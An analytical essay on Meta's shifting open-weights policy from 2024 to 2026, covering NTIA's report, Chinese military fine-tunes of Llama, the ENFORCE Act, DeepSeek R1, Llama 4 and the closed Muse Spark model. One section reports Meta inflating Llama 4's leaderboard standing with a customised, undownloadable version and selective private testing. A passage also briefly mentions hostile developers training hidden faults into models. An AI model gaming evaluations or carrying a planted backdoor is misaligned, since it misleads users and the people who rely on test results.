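Three months matter little for a model that drafts emails but a good deal for one that can find flaws in widely used software, because the software's owners could use the time to fix those flaws. Theft also spreads a model less widely than publication does, because a government that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself, while published weights are available to every government and criminal group at once.

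Andrea Miotti of Control AI summed up Zuckerberg's position to Time: "his solution is just to give it to them for free." Zuckerberg had passed over the alternative of making theft harder, which Meta was doing with its own unreleased models. Meta told NTIA that it treated the weights of its frontier systems as core intellectual property, limited access to staff who needed it, and watched for insider threats, all of which makes sense only if such precautions sometimes work.

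The remaining objection to closing the models is the harm to American startups and universities. They could still pay to use closed models, but they would lose the freedoms that come with having the weights. Zuckerberg had to show that those freedoms mattered more than the months of lead, but he did not try to compare the two.

People who want America to lead can still disagree about whether its models should be open. In late July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also wrote that the world would build on AI from either democracies or authoritarian states, and that there was "no third option". But he favoured a more controlled and regulated approach, as ChinaTalk's *Sam vs Zuck* pointed out.

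### NTIA's conclusion

NTIA published its report on 30 July, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave current models unrestricted, monitor the risks, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

NTIA accepted part of Meta's argument. It reasoned that if good American models were free, other countries might not bother to build their own and might use Chinese ones less, which would help the United States set norms for AI. But it also noted that a hostile state could adapt American weights for military use and save the cost of training a comparable model. That would undercut American export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to make such training difficult. NTIA said nobody knew how much open models added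 to a hostile state's military research.

NTIA also cited OpenAI, which had caught and disrupted hackers using ChatGPT who were linked to hostile states. Such states evidently use closed models even when open ones exist.

NTIA acknowledged a weakness in the recommendation to wait for evidence. Evidence of a dangerous capability may appear only after someone has developed or released a model that has it. That may be too late for an open model, since Meta had told NTIA that it knew of no technical way to regain control of published weights against a determined and capable opponent.

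### Chinese military researchers and Llama

On 1 November, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers hoped to use later versions for strategic planning and command decisions.

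The test results do not show that ChatBIT was of much military use. According to Pomfret and Pang, it beat models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. The analyst Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identified the rival as Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on a 13-billion-parameter Llama, and explained that the 90 per cent was a claim about Vicuna's general ability. ChatBIT won on scores that measure how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, as one would expect of a model fine-tuned on military dialogue. It also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna did not. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper that introduced it did not say whether it had been put into service.

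Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with 100,000 records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is weaker evidence than she suggested, because Meta had already paid for the rest of the training, so the researchers could manage with that few.

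Sources disagree about which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Reuters named Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, which is when the first Llama came out. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also named Llama 2, while Just Security named Llama 1. Sunny Cheung described a model trained on a trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama. Meta restricted that model to approved researchers and then lost control of it in the leak. If ChatBIT came from it, ChatBIT is better evidence for Zuckerberg's claim that restricted weights leak than for the view that Meta should have restricted Llama.

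Other Chinese papers more clearly involved models Meta had released openly. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker under American sanctions, worked with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on simulated combat forces. These too were studies, and none shows a weapon in use.

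Meta's policy director Molly Montgomery told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Sunny Cheung called such licence terms "paper tigers", and Meta could do little to enforce them in China. Meta's better reply, quoted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), was that a single outdated Llama model was irrelevant when Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster. If so, the Chinese army would have lost little without Llama, although the researchers did choose it, so it must at least have been convenient.

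### Clegg's case for an American standard

Three days after the Reuters report, Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to American agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. He named 14 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Llama's public terms still prohibited military use, so Meta was making an exception for Americans to do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission.

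Meyer thought Meta had foreseen the kind of alarm the Reuters report caused and meant the announcement partly as an answer to it. He thought the announcement was probably not a reaction to the report itself, since Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days.

Clegg's reasoning began with a forecast. As open models improve and spread, "a global open source standard for AI models is likely to emerge", as happened with Linux and with Android, Google's phone software. It will emerge whether or not the United States takes part. Developers everywhere will build on it, so it will become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce. China understands this and is investing heavily to get ahead. The standard ought to be open, transparent and accountable, which for Clegg made the leadership of a democracy committed to international law essential. It follows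 that America gains in both wealth and security when the world adopts American open models. (Llama, with its secret training data, was an awkward candidate for a transparent standard.)

His examples and Meta's in March are "standards" in different senses. 5G is a specification, and a phone that does not follow it cannot connect to the network. Android is a popular product that many other products depend on. A phone maker can drop it but will lose the apps written for it. In both cases leaving is difficult, so an early leader can stay ahead for decades.

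A developer can usually switch to a competing language model with modest work. Several model families can share the market, and one good release can change which is most popular. The forecast is more plausible for banks and power companies, which may keep a model for years once they have approved it. Elsewhere, becoming the standard or losing that position matters less than Clegg implied. In August 2026, Zuckerberg was still calling for American open models to be the world's best, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), though Chinese models led at the time.

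### Do a model's values travel with it?

Meta said it mattered who made the standard because American models would learn from data reflecting American values and would not be fine-tuned to censor. Clegg likewise hoped for digital infrastructure "rooted in democratic values and safeguards".

His two examples do not support this. Linus Torvalds began Linux as a student in Helsinki, but nobody thinks that using it spreads Finnish values. Chinese companies sell phones that run versions of Android, an American system, while complying with Chinese censorship.

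Unlike an operating system, a language model produces words, which helps Clegg's argument. Its training affects how it describes a war, or whether it will discuss the Tiananmen Square killings at all. Anyone who uses the model unmodified, as Zuckerberg expected most people to do with Llama, gets the choices made in its training. For example, a school that adopts Llama to save money will probably also get American assumptions.

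But anyone who dislikes an open model's values can fine-tune it, as the Academy of Military Science did. NTIA wrote that American open weights could steer AI towards democratic values, but that it was "not a given" that applications built on them would preserve those values. An American standard would therefore influence people with no strong objection to American values more than the governments that Clegg was worried about. Fine-tuning can also weaken the censorship in a Chinese model, which makes a Chinese standard less dangerous to free speech than Meta suggested.

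A bank or a power company has a stronger reason to care who trained its model, because a hostile developer could train in a hidden fault that testing might miss. Clegg could have made a better argument from this risk than he did from values, but the same argument also counts against Llama. Meta had told NTIA that other countries were building competing models partly to stay independent of the United States. Lockheed Martin and Palantir were bringing Llama to the American military, which was unlikely to reassure governments with that worry.

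### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew the opposite conclusion from the Reuters report, saying it showed the need for his ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands". He had introduced the bill on 8 May 2024, and his committee approved it 43 to 3 two weeks later, according to LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could already stop exports of advanced chips, but its authority over AI models was unclear. The bill would have allowed the bureau to require a licence to export "covered" AI systems, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024). A system was covered if it had capabilities that posed a serious risk to national security, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, enabling cyberattacks or evading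 human control.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) supported the bill on the grounds that the most advanced models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but, unlike missiles, almost nothing to move across a border. The bill imposed no controls itself, and the government could later tailor any controls to specific threats.

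That flexibility exists only for closed models, which a company can sell to Japan and refuse to China, because people in any country can download open weights. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil-liberties and technology groups warned the committee that the bill would let the department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They noted that the bill listed national security harms only as examples, so officials could add others. They also raised the First Amendment, since a federal appeals court had held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, though lawyers disagree about whether weights are.

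Export rules already exempt published software, but only if its publisher places no restrictions on passing it on. The ACLU doubted that AI models with restrictive licences would qualify, and asked Congress to make sure they did. Meta cited licence terms such as Llama's ban on military use to show it was responsible, but those terms might have disqualified Llama from the exemption. Meyer thought it could be even harder to persuade Washington that a truly open standard was in its national security interest.

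In May, McCaul had told his committee that the bill would allow controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In November, however, his main example was an open model. It was a poor example, because a 13-billion-parameter Llama from 2023 could hardly have met the bill's own definition of a serious risk.

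Just Security made that point about the old Llama, which it called "ancient by AI standards", and then discussed the downsides of restrictions. Many countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so an open one may be their only way to help develop the technology. By late 2024 some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and their use was growing in poorer countries. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, those countries could still download Chinese models, and American companies would lose the market.

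This is a good argument against controlling models like the Llamas of 2023 and 2024, since China had equivalents, but it is much weaker for the systems the bill was meant to cover. If a model made a biological weapon easier to build, its popularity in poorer countries would be a reason to worry, and the existence of a weaker Chinese model would not make it safe to publish. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that controls could work in any case, because Chinese and American scientists collaborate so closely. "Can you keep them (China) out of the cookie jar?" he asked Reuters. "No, I don't see how you can."

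The ENFORCE Act never became law, so Meta remained free to publish its weights abroad.

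## January to June 2025: DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Meta's missed forecast

In November 2024 Clegg warned that China was investing heavily in open models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 at mathematics and programming. No American company had released the weights of a model as good.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method. An earlier version had reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers and make its language consistent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems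 and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Next they had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned it on those and on material for other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful.

DeepSeek said it had needed only a fraction of the usual money and computing power. American and European technology shares lost nearly $1 trillion in a day, Fortune (2025) reported, but Wall Street thought the news was good for Meta. That makes sense, because a cheaper method would lower Meta's costs without threatening its advertising income.

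R1 supported Zuckerberg's prediction that open models would catch up with closed ones. It fitted less well with Meta's argument to the Commerce Department that other countries would supply the world's open models if Washington restricted American ones. A Chinese company had taken the lead even though Washington had imposed no restrictions, so the freedom to publish was not enough to keep American models the standard.

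R1 also made it less likely that the standard would be Llama. If good models were becoming cheap to train, more companies could make them, and Meta's wealth would be less of an advantage. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive text that programmers have used for decades, which does not limit the number of users or forbid any field of use. R1 therefore met the Open Source Initiative's older test for open source, which looks only at the licence and which Llama failed.

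### "An American standard"

Zuckerberg answered questions about DeepSeek on Meta's quarterly call with investors on 29 January. According to the transcript (Meta, 2025), he began by renewing his forecast, saying that 2025 could well be the year when Llama and open source became "the most advanced and widely used AI models". He said the goal for Llama 3 had been to compete with closed models, and the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead".

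When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Zuckerberg how his views on openness were changing, he returned to the example of Meta's published server designs. He said Meta "weren't first to building the system", so keeping the designs secret would not have been much of an advantage. He expected chipmakers and others to optimise their products for Llama, as suppliers had done for the servers.

This is a good reason for a company that is behind to publish its work, but a much weaker one for a company in the lead. Zuckerberg had just said he wanted Llama 4 to lead, and if it had, the comparison with Meta's servers would no longer have applied.

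He then turned to China. "There's going to be an open source standard globally," he said, and for America's national advantage "it's important that it's an American standard". He said the news about DeepSeek had "only strengthened our conviction" that Meta was right to focus on this. The argument suited the new Trump administration, which he now had to persuade and had already welcomed as one that "prioritizes American technology winning".

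R1 made the question of whose models the world would use more urgent. That gave the United States a reason to want an American company to publish a leading model, but it did not give Meta a reason to pay for one. Zuckerberg told another analyst that DeepSeek had made advances "that we will hope to implement in our systems", which Meta could do whether or not it published its own models.

The same analyst asked whether cheaper training would change how much Meta needed to invest. Meta planned capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion that year. Zuckerberg thought it was too early to say, but he pointed out that reasoning models need more computing power each time they answer, and that Meta had billions of users to serve. This need for computing power helps the case for openness, because a rival who downloads Llama does not get Meta's data centres.

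Zuckerberg also said on the call that he expected 2025 to be the year it became possible to build an AI engineer about as good as a mid-level human one, and that whichever company did so first would have "a meaningful advantage" in advancing its own AI research. This counts against his July 2024 argument that giving away any one model gives away little because competition would stay close. A model that helps build the next one faster is an exception, since a short lead could grow. He did not expect the engineer to be "an external product anytime soon", and said Meta would use it for its own development.

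### When Meta would keep a model closed

Patel had asked Zuckerberg in April 2024 to write down in advance what would stop a release, and Zuckerberg had not done so. The next month Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made around a summit in Seoul, including one to identify thresholds of intolerable risk. Meta (2025) published the Frontier AI Framework in response on 3 February 2025.

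Meta started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to "threat scenarios", each describing an essential part of how such a catastrophe could happen. It then sorted models into tiers by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario.

| Tier | Effect of the model | What Meta said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a threat scenario | Release it, with precautions that depend on the test results |
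| High | Significant help, but not enough to make a scenario possible | Not release it, limit access to a core research team, and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |

Three of the six catastrophes involve computers: an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three involve weapons: people of low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups producing high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents, and skilled groups producing high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

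The framework departed from Zuckerberg's letter, in which he had argued that if everyone had similar models, institutions with more computing power could check attackers. It commits Meta to withholding a high-risk model even though defenders could use it too, so Meta had accepted that for some abilities the defenders' greater computing power might not be enough. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, called the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but noted that Meta had already committed in Seoul to setting thresholds.

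The group also objected that the framework covered only misuse. Zuckerberg's letter had classed most catastrophic scenarios as unintentional harm, so by his account the framework left out the larger part of the danger. Meta later covered loss of control in a successor document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

The critical tier also covers fewer models than it appears to, because a model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could guide a small group through making a weapon, the group could use either one, so on a literal reading neither model would be critical.

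The high tier could still apply to both models, but only until one of them became public. Meta said it would measure how much a model helped by comparing people who had it with people who had textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". That is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, because withholding a model does little good when people can already download an equally dangerous one. But Zuckerberg's letter had used a web search as the baseline, and the new baseline rises with every release, so small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. After January 2025 the existing models included R1, so a release by DeepSeek could make a model acceptable for Meta to publish.

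Meta set no numerical limits, writing that the science of testing was not yet robust enough for them. It said senior leaders would approve the final assessment of how much a model helps. The decision therefore depended on Meta's judgement, as it had in 2024, though outsiders now had written categories to hold the company to.

Meta could still release a high-risk model if it found ways to reduce the risk. Its examples were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking users who were under sanctions or in particular countries, and releasing in stages. Most of these work only while the developer controls access to the model, and users of an open model can undo the fine-tuning. Meta said it would assess each model for the kind of release it planned, allowing for the tools an attacker might add. If it did this strictly, it could find a model too dangerous to publish but safe enough to offer as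 a closed service, which would give it a principled reason to keep that model closed while still arguing for openness in general.

Meta showed no sign of wanting to use it, and wrote in the framework that it intended to continue releasing models openly. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta declared that open sourcing AI "is not optional" and that American leadership in technology, the economy and national security depended on it. This is compatible with withholding a tier of models if it is read as a general policy, but not if it is taken literally.

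### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It had reportedly delayed the launch several times because the models missed its own technical targets, according to The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025). Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), introduced two downloadable models, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion, and previewed Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion and was still in training.

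These were Meta's first models with a "mixture of experts" design. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Many of Maverick's layers have 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token to only one of them plus a block that all tokens share. Maverick therefore uses 17 billion parameters per token, about a twenty-fourth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and costs much less to run. It needs nearly as much memory, though, because any expert might be needed next. Scout fits on a single H100 chip if each parameter takes up half a byte.

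Maverick was clearly better than the model it replaced. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of the public documents, reproduces Meta's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Maverick got 69.8 per cent right and Llama 3.1 405B got 49.0. On a programming test the scores were 43.4 and 27.7. Before instruction training, however, Maverick was barely ahead on a broad test of knowledge (85.5 against 85.2) and slightly behind on a multilingual one. Training Scout and Maverick took 7.38 million chip-hours, less than a fifth of the total for the Llama 3.1 models, but the 7.38 million excludes Behemoth, from which Meta had distilled Maverick.

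Zuckerberg had promised more than an improvement on the last Llama. Meta compared Maverick with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it had used for comparison nine months earlier. It described Maverick as comparable on reasoning and coding to the latest version of DeepSeek's V3, which was not a reasoning model. In January Zuckerberg had told investors that Meta's reasoning models were "looking good", but the April release did not include one.

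Llama 4's licence was another obstacle to its becoming a global standard. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta's terms withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Both of the models Meta released were multimodal, so Europeans could use products that others had built with Llama 4 but could not build their own. European developers who wanted an open model could turn to DeepSeek, whose terms contained no such exclusion.

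### The version on the leaderboard

Meta's most impressive result came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of unnamed models. A model's score depends on those votes and on the strength of its opponents. Meta announced a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

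People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the voters' comparisons, changed its rules, and tested the downloadable version. Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

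Meta had partly disclosed the customisation by calling the version experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models. But Meta had used the score to advertise Maverick's value for money, and nobody could download the model that had earned it. This is a particularly bad fault in an open-weight release, which is meant to let other people run the model and get the same results.

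Meta had also tested many versions privately before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta models on LMArena in a single month. The site let a few favoured companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor that also submits models, but their affiliation doesn't change the statistical point that publishing only the best of many scores inflates a model's ranking.

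Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody customises anything. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed closed models to voters more often than most open ones, which gave the closed companies more data to learn from. That was unfair to small open developers, but Meta was not one of them, and its models were among those the site showed most.

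### The forecast against the scores

Regardless of the dispute, Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would be the most advanced family of models from 2025 had failed by April. Even Meta's most favourable result, with a customised version and 27 private attempts, was second place to a closed Google model. The version it released was behind models from 2024.

Behemoth was Meta's remaining chance to lead the industry. Meta said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, and called it the best non-reasoning model on mathematics, multilingual and image tests. These claims were narrower than a claim to lead the industry, and they left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then topped LMArena. Outsiders had to rely on Meta's account of the results, as they do with any closed model. Meta postponed Behemoth in May and had not released it by the end of June.

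Zuckerberg had been more accurate about open models in general. In July 2024 the best open model was slightly behind the best closed ones, and in January 2025 R1 was also close to them. His mistake, which Mowshowitz had noticed when he read the letter, was to treat the progress of open models and the success of Llama as the same thing. The failure damaged the argument that Meta was the company to provide an American standard, but it did not refute the arguments about access or safety, which never depended on Llama being the best.

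Meta's public case stayed the same. It wrote in the Llama 4 announcement that openness "is good for developers, good for Meta, and good for the world", and that the leading models should be openly available. It invited developers to hear more at LlamaCon, its conference on 29 April.

The release did more damage inside the company. As he was leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Heikkilä, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*). He said Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun blamed pressure from Zuckerberg to move faster, which he said had led the team to choose ideas that were "essentially safe and proved" over newer ones from the research lab.

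LeCun's admission fits what LMArena found, but his explanation of the failure deserves more caution. He had had almost no role in Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and he was raising money for a company founded on the belief that such models are a dead end. DeepSeek had succeeded with language models in the same months, so the choice of technology can hardly explain Meta's failure.

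In June Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new effort to build frontier models.

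## July 2025 to July 2026: superintelligence and the closed Muse models

After Llama 4, Zuckerberg rebuilt the organisation that had produced it. On 30 June 2025 he told staff in a memo that everyone working on AI at Meta now belonged to a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang ran it as chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the programming site GitHub, co-led it and oversaw products and applied research. According to McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*, the investment that brought Wang to Meta had bought 49 per cent of Scale AI. Goldman (2025) described the plan in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* as a wager that unlimited capital, top talent and raw computing power would be enough to win.

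The memo left open whether the new unit would publish its models. In mid-July the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the unreleased Llama 4 model, and building a closed model instead. Meta's spokespeople said that month that its position on open source had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models. In August Meta split the unit into four teams, and the one led by Wang was still responsible for developing Llama, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

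### The letter of 30 July 2025

Zuckerberg set out the new unit's purpose in a short public letter, "Personal Superintelligence". He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly but undeniably, as The Decoder quoted him. Superintelligence was now in sight, he wrote, and the open question was what people should use it for. In a video released the same day, he said that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work, while Meta would give every person a superintelligent agent to pursue their own goals. He cited farming as a precedent, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*. About 90 per cent of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, but fewer than 2 per cent now grow the food, and the rest have more time for what they choose to do.

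He dealt with openness in four sentences, which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reproduced. In the first he wrote that the "benefits of superintelligence" should reach the world as broadly as possible. In 2024 he had wanted to share the models themselves. A company can share the benefits of a closed model by putting it in a free app, so this sentence commits Meta to nothing about weights. (Farming fits the new wording better than the old. Farmers got tractors by buying them, and had no need of the manufacturer's drawings.)

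In the next two sentences he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not describe the concerns. Nolan counted among them his warning that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", but that warning is about what companies will do with AI, and publishing weights would not make the problem worse. If anything, people with their own copy of a model would be less vulnerable to whoever wanted to replace them.

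He ended the passage by saying that a free society requires Meta to "empower people as much as possible". Meta had proposed to do this through open weights in 2024, and now proposed to do it through personal superintelligence. People who download a model can keep it, change it and use it against its maker's wishes. An agent on Meta's servers may let its user do far more, but Meta can alter it or take it away.

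In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Read strictly, this is incompatible with closing the most powerful model, because that model's owner would have the most power over other people. He may have meant only that some good models must always be open, which would be consistent with the new letter, but he did not put it that way at the time.

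The two letters differ more on safety. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that even if models could create entirely new harms, institutions with more computing power would check attackers with less, as long as everyone had similar models. That argument was about strong future models, so their arrival should not have been a reason to drop it. Self-improvement does not obviously break it either. If AI can improve itself faster on more chips, a large institution will pull ahead of a criminal who starts from the same weights. The argument does fail if the danger is a system that nobody controls, or an attack that succeeds before anyone can respond. Zuckerberg may have had something like this in mind, but he did not say which step of the 2024 argument he now doubted.

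The letter agrees much better with what Zuckerberg had said in interviews. He had told Fridman in 2023 that he would need to rethink his view of openness as systems approached superintelligence, and he had told Patel in April 2024 that a qualitative change in a model's abilities could stop Meta from releasing it. Meta (2024) had also told the Commerce Department that it was "not dogmatic" about open source, even though openness was in its "corporate DNA". So his caution in July 2025 was an old reservation that he had left out of his best-known statement of the case. He still had not explained how anyone would recognise the qualitative change. The best model Meta had published by then ranked behind models from 2024, so the concerns could only have been about something Meta had yet to build.

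### "We've always open sourced some of our models"

An analyst asked Zuckerberg about the change later the same day, on Meta's quarterly earnings call. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his answer at length. He said that Meta's thinking had not "particularly changed", that the company had always opened some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to keep producing leading open models.

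This is accurate about Meta's output as a whole, since it had withheld models such as Audiobox, its voice generator, but it is misleading about the language models. Meta had released the largest and best versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and developers had come to expect the same of their successors.

He then gave two reasons for holding more back. The first, which was new, was that some models were getting so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta wondered whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". The second was the safety of real superintelligence, for which he referred listeners to the letter.

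Behemoth is an example of what he meant. It had nearly two trillion parameters, which at two bytes each take up almost 4,000 gigabytes, or the memory of about 50 H100 chips, while Llama 3.1 405B needed eleven. But few people ran even the smaller model on their own machines. Most rented it from cloud companies, which can spread the cost of 50 chips over thousands of customers. A very large open model is also useful to people who never run it for long, because they can distil it into a smaller one, as Meta had done with Behemoth to make Maverick.

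The remark about competitors is harder to reconcile with 2024, when Zuckerberg had written that giving away any one model would not give away a massive advantage. His reason was that competition was close, and it still was in July 2025. OpenAI and Google, which were ahead of Meta, had little to learn from its weights. Companies behind Meta had more to gain, but in 2024 he had presented helping them as a benefit of openness. Engadget thought he was preparing for a much less open superintelligence, and Meta's next model was indeed closed.

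### LeCun leaves

Yann LeCun, who had pushed for the open release of Llama 2 in 2023, announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. Since the reorganisation he had reported to Wang, who was less than half his age. LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but lacked experience of research and of how researchers work, and that a researcher like himself should not be told what to do.

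His main stated reason was scientific. He believed that language models would not lead to superintelligence, and that AI would have to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. Meta had just spent billions of dollars on people who believed the opposite. He said he could pursue his approach better outside Meta.

He left months before Meta released its first closed flagship, and he did not present his departure as a protest against closed models. But he had been the most senior person at Meta who defended openness as a principle of research. The people who now decided what to publish had come from companies that sold data, software and access to models.

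### Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described a reasoning model that accepts images as well as text, uses software tools and can divide a problem among several agents. In its "Contemplating" mode the agents reason in parallel, so the model can use more computing power on a hard question without making the user wait much longer. In that mode it scored 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists, and 38 per cent on a test of scientific research problems. More than 1,000 doctors helped prepare its health training data. Meta admitted that it was still behind in programming and in long autonomous tasks.

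Meta had also rebuilt its training method over nine months. Its researchers trained a series of small models to measure how performance grows with computing power, and calculated that the new method could equal Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power Maverick had taken. They also found the method more efficient than the leading "base models available for comparison". A base model is one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Companies with closed models rarely let outsiders use their base models, so Meta was presumably comparing itself with developers who publish their weights. Outsiders could not make the same comparison with Muse Spark, because Meta kept its weights private.

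Muse Spark was the first flagship language model that Meta finished, put into its products and declined to publish. The Decoder called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, which overlooks Audiobox and Behemoth. The model ran Meta's assistant, but at first Meta offered outsiders only a private preview for selected partners. That made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Meta's shares rose 6 per cent on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). In 2024 Zuckerberg had complained that investors treated openness as a pause between proprietary phases.

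Meta gave no reason in its technical announcement for keeping the weights private. It said elsewhere that it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would come to include new open-source models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. The Next Web (2026) noted that Meta was presenting the closure as temporary. Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg gave a date or conditions, so developers could not plan around an open release, though Meta published the weights of a Muse model six months later.

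The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that for many developers who had built on Llama, the release "landed as a loss". He quoted one who called it a major fumble that Meta could still fix. Another said that Llama had been the face of open-source AI for years and that the scene had changed with hardly any warning. Osmani was more sympathetic to Meta. He thought publishing a frontier model had become "a genuinely fraught decision", with competition, safety and regulation all pushing companies towards caution, and he hoped Meta would reconsider. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model led on some tests of health and image understanding but fell short in programming and agentic work. Many of the disappointed developers wanted a model for programming, so the one they had lost access to was not yet the best tool for them.

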